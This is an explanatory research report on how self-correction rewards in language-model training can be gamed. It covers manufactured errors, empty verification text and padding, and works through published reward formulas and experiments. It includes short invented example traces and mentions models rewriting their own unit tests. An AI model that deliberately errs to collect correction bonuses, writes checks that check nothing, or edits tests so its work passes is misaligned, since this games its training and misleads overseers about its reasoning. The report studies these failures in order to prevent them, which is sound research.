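# How rewards for reflection and self-correction are gamed by manufactured errors

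## What is rewarded when a model is trained to correct itself?

In language model research, self-correction means that a model returns to an answer it has produced, finds what is wrong and repairs it. Several groups have trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a scorer gives each of the model's outputs a number, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The weakness of rewarding repairs is that a model can earn the reward only if it has made a mistake. Training may then make repairable mistakes more common, or fill the model's reasoning with text that looks like checking but doesn't check anything. Both would be reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without achieving what the designers wanted.

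### How a score becomes credit

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that picks the next action based on the current situation. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the situation is all the text so far. In mathematics and programming, a program usually scores the model's work by comparing the final answer with a stored reference or running the code against tests, and returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The reference answer is available only in training, so in ordinary use the model must judge for itself whether it has made a mistake.

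When an output contains more than one scored answer, the training algorithm assigns credit for each reward to particular tokens using the return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after a given token. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. Suppose a model answers a question, then reviews it and answers again, earning r1 for the first answer and r2 for the second. The return of the first answer is r1 + γ·r2, so the first answer gets full credit for the second answer's reward when γ = 1 and none when γ = 0.

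Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same problem, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two outputs in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right outputs and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

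This procedure rewards each output as a whole. When the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, every token receives the same credit, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows formally. If a solution succeeds because of a single step in the middle, training reinforces its preamble and filler as strongly as that step. In the standard form that *PBSD* (2026) sets out for conversations, all the model's turns share one advantage, so a poor first answer gets the credit that a good second answer earned. *Know When to Stop* (2026) lists exceptions, which divide the credit more finely using learned token weights, external judges, or estimates from sampled continuations.

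### Revising in a second turn and backtracking inside one trace

In the simplest arrangement, the model answers a question, receives a fixed instruction to look for errors, and answers again. In one published example, the model must find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. It first reduces the product to 192 but gives the remainder as 1. The instruction does not reveal whether that answer was right. In its revision, the model works in smaller steps and gets the correct remainder, 3. The first answer and the revision can be right→right, wrong→right, right→wrong or wrong→wrong. The two answers are separate pieces of text, so the answer check can score each one.

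Reasoning models mostly correct themselves within a single trace, the continuous text from the start of the reasoning to the final answer. *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model calculates the apparent magnitude of a distant star as 7.58, rechecks the steps, gets 20.39, writes a marker that declares the first answer wrong, and sets out the corrected solution. The model decides without outside instruction whether to check, how often, and when to stop. What counts as the first attempt is also less clear, since the model may abandon a partial idea before it gives any answer.

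### Paying for the answer or for the steps

A reward can depend on the final answer alone or on the steps that led to it. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both on traces in which the model alternates between solving the problem and verifying its latest solution. Their final-answer reward is +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. Their process reward scores each action separately. A solution gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a verification gets +1 if its verdict agrees with the answer check and −1 if it does not.

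Suppose a trace contains a wrong solution, a verdict that it is wrong, a right solution, and a verdict that it is right. The final-answer reward is +1, the same as for a trace that was right immediately. The process rewards are −1, +1, +1 and +1. Ma and colleagues credit each action with its own reward, less a baseline taken from comparable actions, so the wrong solution keeps its −1. Adding the process rewards together would give +2, the same total as for one right solution and one right verdict, and would leave the early mistake without a penalty.

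Scoring the steps more strictly sometimes gave less accurate answers. Ma and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 36.7% across seven mathematics benchmarks after initial fine-tuning. Further training raised this to 38.2% with the process reward and 40.3% with the final-answer reward.

Ma and colleagues could score each solution because each one ended in an answer. Most reasoning steps don't end in an answer, so developers train a separate model, called a process reward model, to judge them. Developers first built these models for short solutions, in which one error usually made everything after it wrong, so the convention was to find the first wrong step and stop. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), ProcessBench, a common test of these models, still requires them only to identify the first wrong step or judge the whole solution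 correct.

The convention fails on traces that contain errors and then correct them. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three openly available process reward models on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one free of errors and the other containing mistakes that the solver had corrected. The best model recognised 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones as correct. The weakest recognised 79% and 27%.

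A recovery-aware verifier is a checker that also judges whether a trace catches and repairs its errors. Yang and colleagues built theirs on two labelling rules. The first, "error propagation", marks a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. Under the second, "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right, though the original mistake stays marked as wrong. A reasoning model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million labelled examples. The verifier trained on them reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.83 on single steps, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative.

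Explicit rules of this kind matter because a popular shortcut for labeling reasoning steps hides repaired errors. The shortcut samples several continuations from a step and labels the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. A model that is good at repair will often reach the right answer from a wrong step too, and the wrong step is then labeled correct in the training data. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counters this by using a prompt to check whether the step itself is correct, even if the later reasoning succeeds.

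### Why anyone pays for correction: SCoRe

A reward for correct final answers already rewards every successful self-correction, but a separate reward may be added because models trained without one often did not learn to correct themselves. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that self-correction emerged on its own when it trained its R1 model with rewards for little more than final answers. However, Xiong and colleagues found, in preliminary experiments and in open replications by others, that the base models already corrected themselves occasionally and that this training did not consistently strengthen the behavior.

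The historical case for rewarding correction separately comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google DeepMind's SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). The researchers started from Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

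Training the model to imitate corrections did not solve this. Fine-tuning on its own successful repairs made the loss slightly worse, and fine-tuning on wrong answers artificially paired with right ones led to a gain of only 1.8 points between attempts. The fine-tuned models had become less likely to edit their answers at all.

Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its answers, rewarding only the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon made few changes to its first answers, which they call "behaviour collapse".

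Their explanation is that two strategies score equally well on the training problems. A policy can learn to correct weak first answers, or it can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The same weights produce both attempts, so the policy can learn the second strategy even when the first attempt earns no direct reward. Only the first strategy gives the model a skill it can use on new problems where its first answer is wrong, but the reward does not favour that strategy.

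SCoRe tilts the balance in two stages. Stage I rewards the second attempt while a strong penalty holds the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. (The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) Since the policy cannot easily improve its first answers, it has to earn its reward by revising them. Stage II rewards both attempts for being right and adds a bonus to the second:

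bonus = α(r2 − r1), with α = 10

Leaving aside a small KL penalty, Stage II combines the ordinary reward for a right answer with a bonus that depends on how the revision changes correctness. The bonus is +10 when the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, −10 when it does the reverse, and zero when correctness is unchanged. The +10 is a correction bonus, an extra reward for repairing a mistake.

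| Outcome | First attempt earns | Revision earns |
|---|---|---|
| right→right | 1 | 1 |
| wrong→right | 0 | 11 |
| right→wrong | 1 | −10 |
| wrong→wrong | 0 | 0 |

A revision that corrects a wrong answer earns eleven times as much reward as one that confirms an already correct answer. But Kumar and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so none of the revision's reward is credited to the tokens of the first attempt.

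The results on MATH are below, as percentages of problems. Kumar and colleagues report both accuracies. For the untrained and fully trained models, they also report the wrong→right and right→wrong shares, and the other two shares follow by subtraction.

| | First attempt right | Revision right | right→right | wrong→right | right→wrong | wrong→wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
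| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 34.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | – | – | – | – |

The change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second went from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Most of this came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which fell by 14.4 points as a share of all problems. The share in which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points, but this understates the improvement because there were fewer wrong answers left to correct. As a proportion of wrong first attempts, corrections rose from a little under 10% to 14.5%.

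The bonus improved revisions less than its size might suggest. The revision was right on 64.4% of problems with the bonus and 62.6% without it, a difference of 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. Dropping Stage I instead gave 59.2% on the first attempt and 61.4% on the revision. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, so on this test rewarding repairs heavily did not make first answers worse.

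On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the trained model scored 52.4% on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second, while the base model scored 53.7% and 56.7%. The trained model's first attempts were slightly worse than the base model's, but the difference is only about two problems, too few to draw a conclusion from. Small models gained less. The ICLR version of the paper, published under the same title (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), added runs on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. After both training stages, that model scored 23.0% and then 24.0% on MATH, compared with 16.8% on both attempts before training. The recipe is still a standard point of comparison, and Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) re-implemented it on two other open models in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*.

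### Three ways to earn the reward without the skill

The answer check cannot detect whether a correction was needed only because training had made the mistake more likely, or whether a passage that looks like checking actually checked anything. This allows three exploits. The traces below are invented, and all end in the right answer.

A **manufactured error** is a mistake that training has made more likely because repairing it earns a reward.

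> 17 × 6 = 92. Wait, let me check that. 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, which makes 102. The answer is 102.

A model that had never received a correction bonus could write the same text after an ordinary mistake, so the text alone doesn't show that the error was manufactured. The term means that the policy now gets such products wrong at first more often than it would have without the bonus. Showing this requires comparing training runs, or stages of one run. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to err, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever came before a high reward, whether or not the model represents a plan.

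An **empty check** is text that has the form of verification but could not have changed the answer.

> 17 × 6 = 102. Let me verify this carefully. Going back over the calculation, each step is consistent with the one before. The answer is confirmed: 102.

The passage mentions no number except the answer. If the first line had said 92, the same sentences could have followed and confirmed 92. A practical way to test such a check is to give it a wrong answer and see whether it ever detects the error.

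**Padding** consists of hedges, restatements and repeated checks that lengthen a trace without improving its answer.

> 17 × 6 = 102, though I may be wrong. 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102. Let me try another way: 20 × 6 is 120, less 18, is 102. Perhaps I should add it up as well: 17, 34, 51, 68, 85, 102. It does seem to be 102.

Each of these is a real calculation that could have exposed an error, so none of them is an empty check. The first was arguably worth doing, but the later ones add length and a cautious tone to an answer that was already settled. How many checks are too many depends on the problem. A second method is unnecessary for 17 × 6 but may catch a serious error in a long proof. A trace can contain both padding and empty checks, and a long run of empty checks is also padding.

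## When does it pay to make a mistake and then fix it?

Training favors manufactured errors only if it credits the mistake with enough of the reward for the repair. A bonus that reinforces only the revision doesn't encourage the policy to start with an error. If training spreads the same bonus over the whole trace, a wrong start can receive more reward than a right one. The derivation below is this report's own and uses published reward formulas.

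### The first-attempt margin

In SCoRe's Stage II, the first attempt earns r1 and the revision earns r2 + α(r2 − r1), where each r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The credit share λ is the fraction of the revision's reward that also reinforces the tokens of the first attempt. Those tokens then receive

credit = r1 + λ[r2 + α(r2 − r1)]

In a right→right trace the bonus is zero, and the first attempt receives 1 + λ. In a wrong→right trace it earns nothing directly but receives λ(1 + α) from the revision. The first-attempt margin is the difference between the two:

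margin = (1 + λ) − λ(1 + α) = 1 − λα

The 1 is the direct reward for a right first attempt, and λα is the part of the correction bonus credited to a wrong first attempt. The ordinary reward for a right revision cancels out because both traces earn it. A policy that is certain to end up right earns more by starting right when the margin is positive and by starting wrong when it is negative.

The margin reaches zero at λ = 1/α, so a larger bonus leaves less room for sharing credit. With α at 1 or below, no credit share between 0 and 1 makes the margin negative. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, however, and used 10. The credit that the first attempt would then receive is:

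| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right→right | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| wrong→right | 0 | 1.1 | 11 |
| right→wrong | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| wrong→wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-attempt margin | +1 | 0 | −9 |

In the invented trace that begins "17 × 6 = 92" and then corrects itself, the tokens of the wrong product receive a credit of 11 at λ = 1. If the trace had begun with 102 and kept it, the tokens of the right product would have received 2.

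### SCoRe's zero discount factor

When each attempt is a separate turn, λ is the discount factor γ between the turns. The Stage II objective that Kumar and colleagues print adds the rewards of both attempts. Taken literally, with the bonus included, that sum is highest for a policy that always gets the first attempt wrong and always corrects it. Such a policy would receive 11 per problem, while a policy that was right on both attempts would receive 2. Exact gradient ascent on the sum would also set λ to 1, because the revision depends on the first attempt, so the revision's reward counts among the first attempt's consequences.

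The actual training avoided this because the discount factor was zero, which kept the margin at +1. Kumar and colleagues give this setting in an appendix on reward design and discuss it only in connection with behaviour collapse. A developer who reimplements the method from the main text could therefore easily miss its importance.

The same appendix describes a run with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, in which the policy still stopped changing its answers. That run doesn't test the incentive to err, since its margin was 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. A test would need to keep α at 10 and raise γ above 0.1, but the appendix reports no such run.

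A zero discount factor doesn't completely isolate the first attempt from the revision, because the same weights produce both attempts and training on the revision changes them. But that training reinforces producing a right answer after a wrong one, and there is no obvious reason it would make first attempts worse.

Abbasloo and Cheng also gave each attempt its own reward when they re-ran SCoRe with α = 10. They used a different advantage estimator for this than in their other runs, which used GRPO with one advantage for the whole exchange.

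### The same bonus with one score for the whole trace

If a developer adds the bonus to an ordinary GRPO trainer without making that switch, the whole trace gets one score. This sets λ to 1, and the margin falls from +1 to −9 even though the bonus formula hasn't changed.

Suppose the policy writes eight traces for one problem. Six are right→right, with a total reward of 2 each, one is wrong→right, with a reward of 11, and one is wrong→wrong, with a reward of 0. The mean is 2.875 and the standard deviation is about 3.14, so the wrong→right trace gets an advantage of +2.59, which also applies to its wrong first answer. The six right→right traces each get −0.28, so the update makes them less likely. If the trainer scored the first attempts separately and subtracted their average, the six right ones would each get +0.25 and the two wrong ones −0.75.

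GRPO also magnifies small margins, because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. In a group with seven right→right traces and one wrong→right trace, the wrong→right trace gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the margin is −9 or −0.25. When every trace in a group ends up right, only the sign of the margin matters, and such groups become more common as the policy improves.

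Discounting token by token helps less than it might seem to. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token and a revision of 500 tokens, λ is about 0.61 and the margin is still about −5. λ would fall to 0.1 only if the revision were roughly 2,300 tokens long.

Within a single reasoning trace, separating the credit is harder still, because the trainer would first have to decide where the first attempt ends.

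### When the repair might fail

So far the revision has always been right. Let q_c be the chance that the revision is right after a right start, and q_e the chance that it is right after a manufactured error. The expected credit for the first attempt is then:

right start: 1 + λ[q_c − α(1 − q_c)]

wrong start: λ·q_e(1 + α)

The first line includes the risk that the revision spoils a right answer and incurs the penalty of α. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

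expected margin = 1 − λα + λ(1 + α)(q_c − q_e)

The last term is the effect of uncertainty. It favours starting with a correct answer whenever the model is better at keeping a correct answer than at fixing a wrong one.

With α = 10, λ = 1 and q_c = 0.95, a right start is worth 1.45. A wrong start is worth 9.9 if the model repairs 90% of its manufactured errors, but only 1.1 if it repairs 10%. At λ = 0.1, a right start is worth 1.045 and a wrong start is worth 0.99 even with the 90% repair rate, so the model no longer gains by making an error on purpose.

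The exploit therefore requires a model that can solve the problem at the first attempt, since otherwise the wrong start is an ordinary mistake, and that can also correct its error afterwards. How reliably it must do so depends on the bonus. With λ = 1 and q_c = 0.95, a deliberate error raises the expected reward once the repair rate exceeds 95% for α = 1, 62% for α = 2, 28% for α = 5 and 13% for α = 10. Only models that repair their errors reliably can exploit a small bonus, but a bonus as large as SCoRe's would reward the exploit even if most repairs failed.

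Kumar and colleagues' results give rough values for both chances. The table below uses these values to calculate what the first attempt would have earned if the researchers had also credited it with all of the revision's reward (λ = 1), which they did not do.

| Model and test | q_c | q_e | Right start | Wrong start | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.30 | 1.07 | −2.37 |
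| MATH, after SCoRe | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.74 | 1.60 | +0.15 |
| HumanEval, before training | 0.91 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.88 | −0.88 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.37 | 3.51 | −2.14 |

The first row is negative because the untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, with a ten-point penalty for each. It repaired few errors, but starting with a wrong answer would still have been safer, because there would have been no right answer to lose.

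These figures are averages over different problems, with the right starts coming mostly from easier problems and the wrong starts from harder ones. A model that makes an error on a problem it can solve would therefore probably repair it more often than the q_e column suggests, and a higher q_e would lower every expected margin. On MATH after training, a repair rate of 16% instead of 14.5% would make the margin negative.

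### Margins in published rewards

The same comparison works for other rewards once their formulas are reduced to what a right→right and a wrong→right trace would earn. *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason about images and text to write a first solution, a reflection on it and a second solution. A right first solution earns 0.5. The reflection adds 0.25 if it keeps a right answer and 0.5 if it corrects a wrong one. Without the terms for format and length, a right→right trace earns 0.75 and a wrong→right trace 0.5, so the margin is +0.25. SRPO uses GRPO, so λ is already 1. The margin is positive because the 0.5 accuracy reward depends on the first solution. If it depended on the final answer, as it does in many other systems, the wrong→right trace would earn 1 and the margin would be −0.25.

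CoCoS, a method for training small models to correct their own code, has a negative margin as published. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, define its reward for two attempts as

R = γ·r1 + (r2 − r1), with γ = 0.5

This simplifies to r2 − 0.5·r1. Here γ sets the weight of the first attempt's reward, rather than discounting later rewards as it usually does. The single score R multiplies the update for both attempts, so λ is 1. A right→right trace earns 0.5 and a wrong→right trace earns 1, so the margin is −0.5.

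Cho and colleagues warn that a reward based only on the difference r2 − r1 may lead the model to degrade its first answer on purpose, and they introduce the γ term to prevent this. The difference alone has a margin of −1, and their correction halves the incentive without removing it. The margin reaches zero only at γ = 1, where the reward no longer depends on the first attempt. Because r1 and r2 are the fractions of unit tests passed, the model can also increase its reward with a first attempt that fails only some of the tests. If the final program passes every test, a first program that passes 60% of them earns 0.2 more than one that passes them all.

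Small models may at first be too poor at repair to earn more reward by making a mistake and then fixing it. In Cho and colleagues' preliminary test, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, given a simple prompt, solved 43.8% of problems on the first attempt. Its revisions corrected a further 1.4% and spoiled 0.6%, so it repaired about one wrong program in forty. If a program counts as correct only when it passes every test, the expected reward under the CoCoS formula would be about 0.49 after a correct first attempt and about 0.02 after a wrong one. For a model that keeps nearly all its correct answers, starting with an error begins to increase its reward when it repairs about half of its wrong answers.

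In Abbasloo and Cheng's Self-Disagreement method, the model answers a question, writes a challenge to its own answer and then gives a final answer. The score adds 1 for a right first answer and 1 for a right final answer, but the final answer counts for 2 if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong. Apart from a smaller reward for judging the challenge correctly, a right→right trace always scores 2. A wrong→right trace also scores 2 if the challenge was wrong, so the margin is zero. If the challenge was right, it scores 1 and the margin is +1.

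| Reward | right→right | wrong→right | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SCoRe Stage II, as trained (λ = 0) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| SCoRe Stage II, one score for the trace (λ = 1) | 2 | 11 | −9 |
| SRPO, as published | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| SRPO, if the accuracy reward judged the final answer | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| CoCoS | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Self-Disagreement, challenge wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |
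| Self-Disagreement, challenge right | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The rewards use different scales, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes. The second and third rows use the same bonus and differ only in how the trainer assigns credit.

The zero for Self-Disagreement is less worrying than it looks, because it assumes that every repair succeeds. In Abbasloo and Cheng's tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B reached the right answer only 3.5% of the time when its first answer and the challenge were both wrong, and it kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 53.3% of the time. At those rates, and with a penalty for giving up a right answer, a right start would earn about 1.3 and a wrong start 0.07. A wrong challenge isn't guaranteed either. In training, the challenge was right on 38% of the items where the first answer was wrong, so even if every repair succeeded, the margin averaged over these items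 would be about +0.38.

### Why a negative margin may not produce the exploit

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the policy has already sampled. If the policy's first answer to a problem is always right, it never writes the trace that corrects a wrong answer and would have earned more reward. Ordinary mistakes supply some of these traces. Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash produced them on 4.6% of MATH problems, and if the rate were the same on every problem, about 31% of groups of eight traces would contain at least one. But most ordinary mistakes happen on hard problems. The exploit can spread to problems the model can solve only if the policy makes a mistake on one of them by chance and fixes it, or carries over a habit of making mistakes from harder problems.

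The choice of training questions affects how often this can happen. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only the questions that the starting model answered correctly more than 5% and at most 60% of the time. The model often gets such questions wrong at first but can sometimes solve them, so training on them gives many chances to reinforce repaired errors if those earn a higher reward than correct first answers.

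A policy can also drop an exploit because its early attempts fail, then take it up again later. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes this for a different kind of reward hacking, in which models learning to write code could overwrite the function that tested it. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. Many outputs tried to rewrite the tests from the first step of training, but most of them wrote new tests that the model's own code couldn't pass. The model then tried to solve the problems properly, had little success, and went back to rewriting the tests with a different strategy. Manufactured errors might follow a similar course, so their absence early in a run is weak evidence that they won't appear later.

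The incentive can reverse during training. With SCoRe's bonus at λ = 1 and a policy that never changes a right answer to a wrong one, a wrong first answer earns more reward on average only if the model corrects more than 18% of its errors. A policy that has undergone behaviour collapse corrects almost none, so it earns more by answering correctly the first time. But the bonus also rewards each successful correction, which pushes the correction rate up. If the rate passes 18%, the same reward begins to favour wrong first answers. A model could therefore learn to correct genuine errors early in a run, and only later gain from making more errors.

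The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model works against the exploit throughout, and its strength can be estimated. If training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, then at the optimum the odds of an outcome are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(extra reward / β). Suppose a model at first errs on 5% of its attempts at a problem it can solve, and always ends up right. The extra reward for erring is then the margin with its sign reversed, and the error rate at the optimum would be:

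| KL weight β | Margin −0.25 | Margin −0.5 | Margin −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 28% | almost 100% |

Kumar and colleagues used these three weights. The table assumes that the reward and the KL divergence keep their original scales. GRPO rescales rewards, so the figures don't carry over to it directly. The figures also describe the optimum of training, which a run of a few thousand steps may never reach.

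Cho and colleagues describe the KL penalty as SCoRe's protection against deliberately degraded first answers, but the penalty on the first attempt is strong only in Stage I, which has no correction bonus. Its weight there is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with only 0.01 in Stage II, where the policy can earn the bonus. On these figures, even the Stage I penalties would do almost nothing against a margin of −9, so SCoRe's protection in Stage II comes from the zero discount factor. A penalty strong enough to hold the first attempt in place can also stop the model from learning. When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's first-attempt penalty to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward fell to zero and training collapsed.

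## Have models in training been seen to manufacture errors?

In one published experiment, adding a correction bonus made a model's first attempts much worse, while its final answers stayed about as good as before. Two other research groups report the same exploit but give no figures. Models trained with SCoRe have also given weaker first answers than comparable models, but ordinary side effects of training could explain that.

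### Measured: a bonus in chart-to-code training

The measured case comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, who trained a model to look at a chart and write code that reproduces it. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. After the first attempt, the training system ran the code and sent back either the rendered chart or an error message, and the model then revised its code. In the runs described here, the reward depended mainly on how closely the chart's type, layout, text and colours matched the original. The whole exchange earned

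R = R2 + γ·R1 + η·B

R1 and R2 are the scores of the first attempt and the revision, each between 0 and 1. B is 1 if the revision scored higher than the first attempt and 0 otherwise, so η is the correction bonus. As in CoCoS, γ is the weight on the first attempt's score, not a discount factor. Both attempts shared one GRPO advantage, so the credit share λ was 1.

Suppose the policy can reach the same final score whatever its first attempt. A first attempt that falls short of that score by d loses γ·d and gains η, so the first-attempt margin is γ·d − η. With γ = 0 and η = 0.1, the margin is −0.1 for any d.

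Tang and colleagues tested the trained models on ChartMimic, a chart-to-code benchmark. Scores are out of 100, and the other figures are percentages.

| Reward | First code runs | First score | Revised code runs | Revised score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (γ = 0, η = 0) | 91.8 | 81.8 | 95.2 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| Bonus (γ = 0, η = 0.1) | 64.5 | 66.7 | 96.0 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 0.3 |
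| Bonus, first attempt also scored (γ = 0.5, η = 0.1) | 96.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 55.6 |

The runs in the first two rows differ only in the bonus, which lowered the first score by 15 points and raised the final score by 0.4. Neither run rewarded the first attempt directly, so that can't explain the fall. A general loss of skill can't explain it either, because the same model wrote good code in its revisions. The model's first attempts scored 75.2 before reinforcement learning, higher after training without the bonus, and lower after training with it.

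This closely fits the definition of a manufactured error. Tang and colleagues go further and describe the model as "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs", but they measured how often it produced bad code and didn't test for intent. They report a single figure for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs. A 15-point fall is too large to dismiss as noise, though its exact size might not repeat.

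The design of the bonus probably explains why the first attempts became so poor. A revision earned the same 0.1 whether it improved the chart slightly or fixed it completely, and a bad first attempt carried no penalty. Starting from very bad code made an improvement almost certain. Repair was also easier than in most self-correction training, because the model could see its rendered chart or read the error message before revising.

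A developer who tracked only the improvement between attempts would have thought this run was a success. Among charts that rendered on both attempts, the average gain from revision rose from 0.2 points to 10.1.

In the third run, the reward also counted the first attempt at half weight. First attempts recovered, but the model went back to repeating its code, and its revisions no longer improved the charts on average. The formula still rewarded cheating with any flaw smaller than 0.2, because the margin, 0.5·d − 0.1, is then negative. A first chart with one wrong colour, corrected in the revision, would have earned almost the full bonus while losing little reward on the first attempt. The policy didn't learn to do this. Tang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the starting model being weak at revision, since its revisions made working charts worse on average. They also tried the same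 reward on a model that had first learned to revise well, but it still repeated its code 81.1% of the time. Even a policy with some skill at revision therefore won't necessarily learn the exploit when the margin is negative.

### Reported without figures: AdaPO and Self-Disagreement

Wang, Guo and colleagues describe a similar collapse in visual question answering in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and fixed rewards for two-turn answers. In one run, a wrong answer followed by a right one earned more than two right answers. Their plot shows the accuracy of first answers on held-out questions collapsing, which they attribute to the model learning to answer wrongly on purpose to collect the reward for correcting itself. In another run, two right answers earned more, and the model's second answers were hardly better than its first.

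The first-attempt margin predicts the direction of the collapse. However, Wang and colleagues don't state the reward values or the size of the fall in their main text, and they don't report how often the wrong first answers were repaired. The repair rate matters because a training run can also collapse for unrelated reasons, and then the second answers would get worse too.

The proposed remedy, AdaPO, adjusts the reward for each question according to how often the policy's first answers to it are wrong. The worked example sets the threshold at an error rate of 60%. At an error rate of 50%, the reward is 1.1 for keeping a right answer and 0.9 for repairing a wrong one. Extending the same linear formula to an error rate of 90% gives rewards of 0.7 and 1.3, so repairing a wrong answer is then rewarded 0.6 more than keeping a right one.

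On hard questions, above the threshold, the formula gives wrong first answers a higher reward if the policy can repair them. Each additional wrong answer also raises the error rate, which increases the reward for repairing the next one. Below the threshold, the same feedback favours right first answers. AdaPO counters the incentive above the threshold by strengthening the KL penalty on the first answer whenever correction gets the higher reward. Without this adjustment, first-answer accuracy averaged 56.2% over eight benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for the full method. When Wang and colleagues removed the adaptive rewards and rewarded right→right and wrong→right equally (a margin of zero), first-answer accuracy averaged 55.1%, close to the untrained model's 55.4%, so the collapse did not appear.

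Abbasloo and Cheng report the exploit in their own work on Self-Disagreement, where the model challenges its own first answer. They write that it "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but they don't say which model or version of the reward produced it, or how far accuracy fell. The final version of the reward has a margin of zero or above when repairs succeed, so they may have observed the exploit with an earlier version.

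They give three checks on the models they finally trained:

- First-answer accuracy, compared at the same training step, did not fall in the runs that used the full exchange. Abbasloo and Cheng call this a control and not a result, because training raised first-answer accuracy under every reward they tried.
- The final answer reproduced the challenge's answer 69.3% of the time when the reward covered only the first answer. With a reward for judging the challenge correctly, the rate fell to between 39.3% and 41.9%. It was 70.5% when they removed the judgment.
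- Unreadable answers made up less than 2% of both first and final answers, except in the first attempts of their SCoRe run on Gemma-2 9B.

The copying check rules out one way of manufacturing a gain, in which the model writes a poor first answer and takes the right one from the challenge. It would miss a model that made an error and then repaired it without help. The accuracy check covers both cases but only in aggregate, so general improvement could hide a few manufactured errors. Abbasloo and Cheng also point out that their checks are one-sided, since a model that refused every valid challenge would pass all of them.

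One of their comparisons comes closer to testing the incentive. It used a version of the reward that gave 0.5 for a right first answer and 1 more for keeping it, but 2.3 for a wrong first answer that the model corrected after a wrong challenge. The margin was therefore −0.8, and both answers shared one advantage. First-answer accuracy was 70.6% on 327 questions, compared with 69.1% under a reward for the first answer alone. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference of about five questions means little. Accuracy did not collapse, probably because the untrained model rarely managed such repairs, so a deliberate error would usually have earned nothing.

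### Suspected: weaker first answers after SCoRe training

Both groups also trained SCoRe models for comparison, and both found cases where SCoRe's first answers were worse than those of other trained models. Because SCoRe has a large correction bonus, manufactured errors are an obvious possible explanation.

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight benchmarks. On seven of them, the model trained with SCoRe gave less accurate first answers than the untrained model. The averages below are percentages calculated from their results for each benchmark.

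| Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 47.8 |
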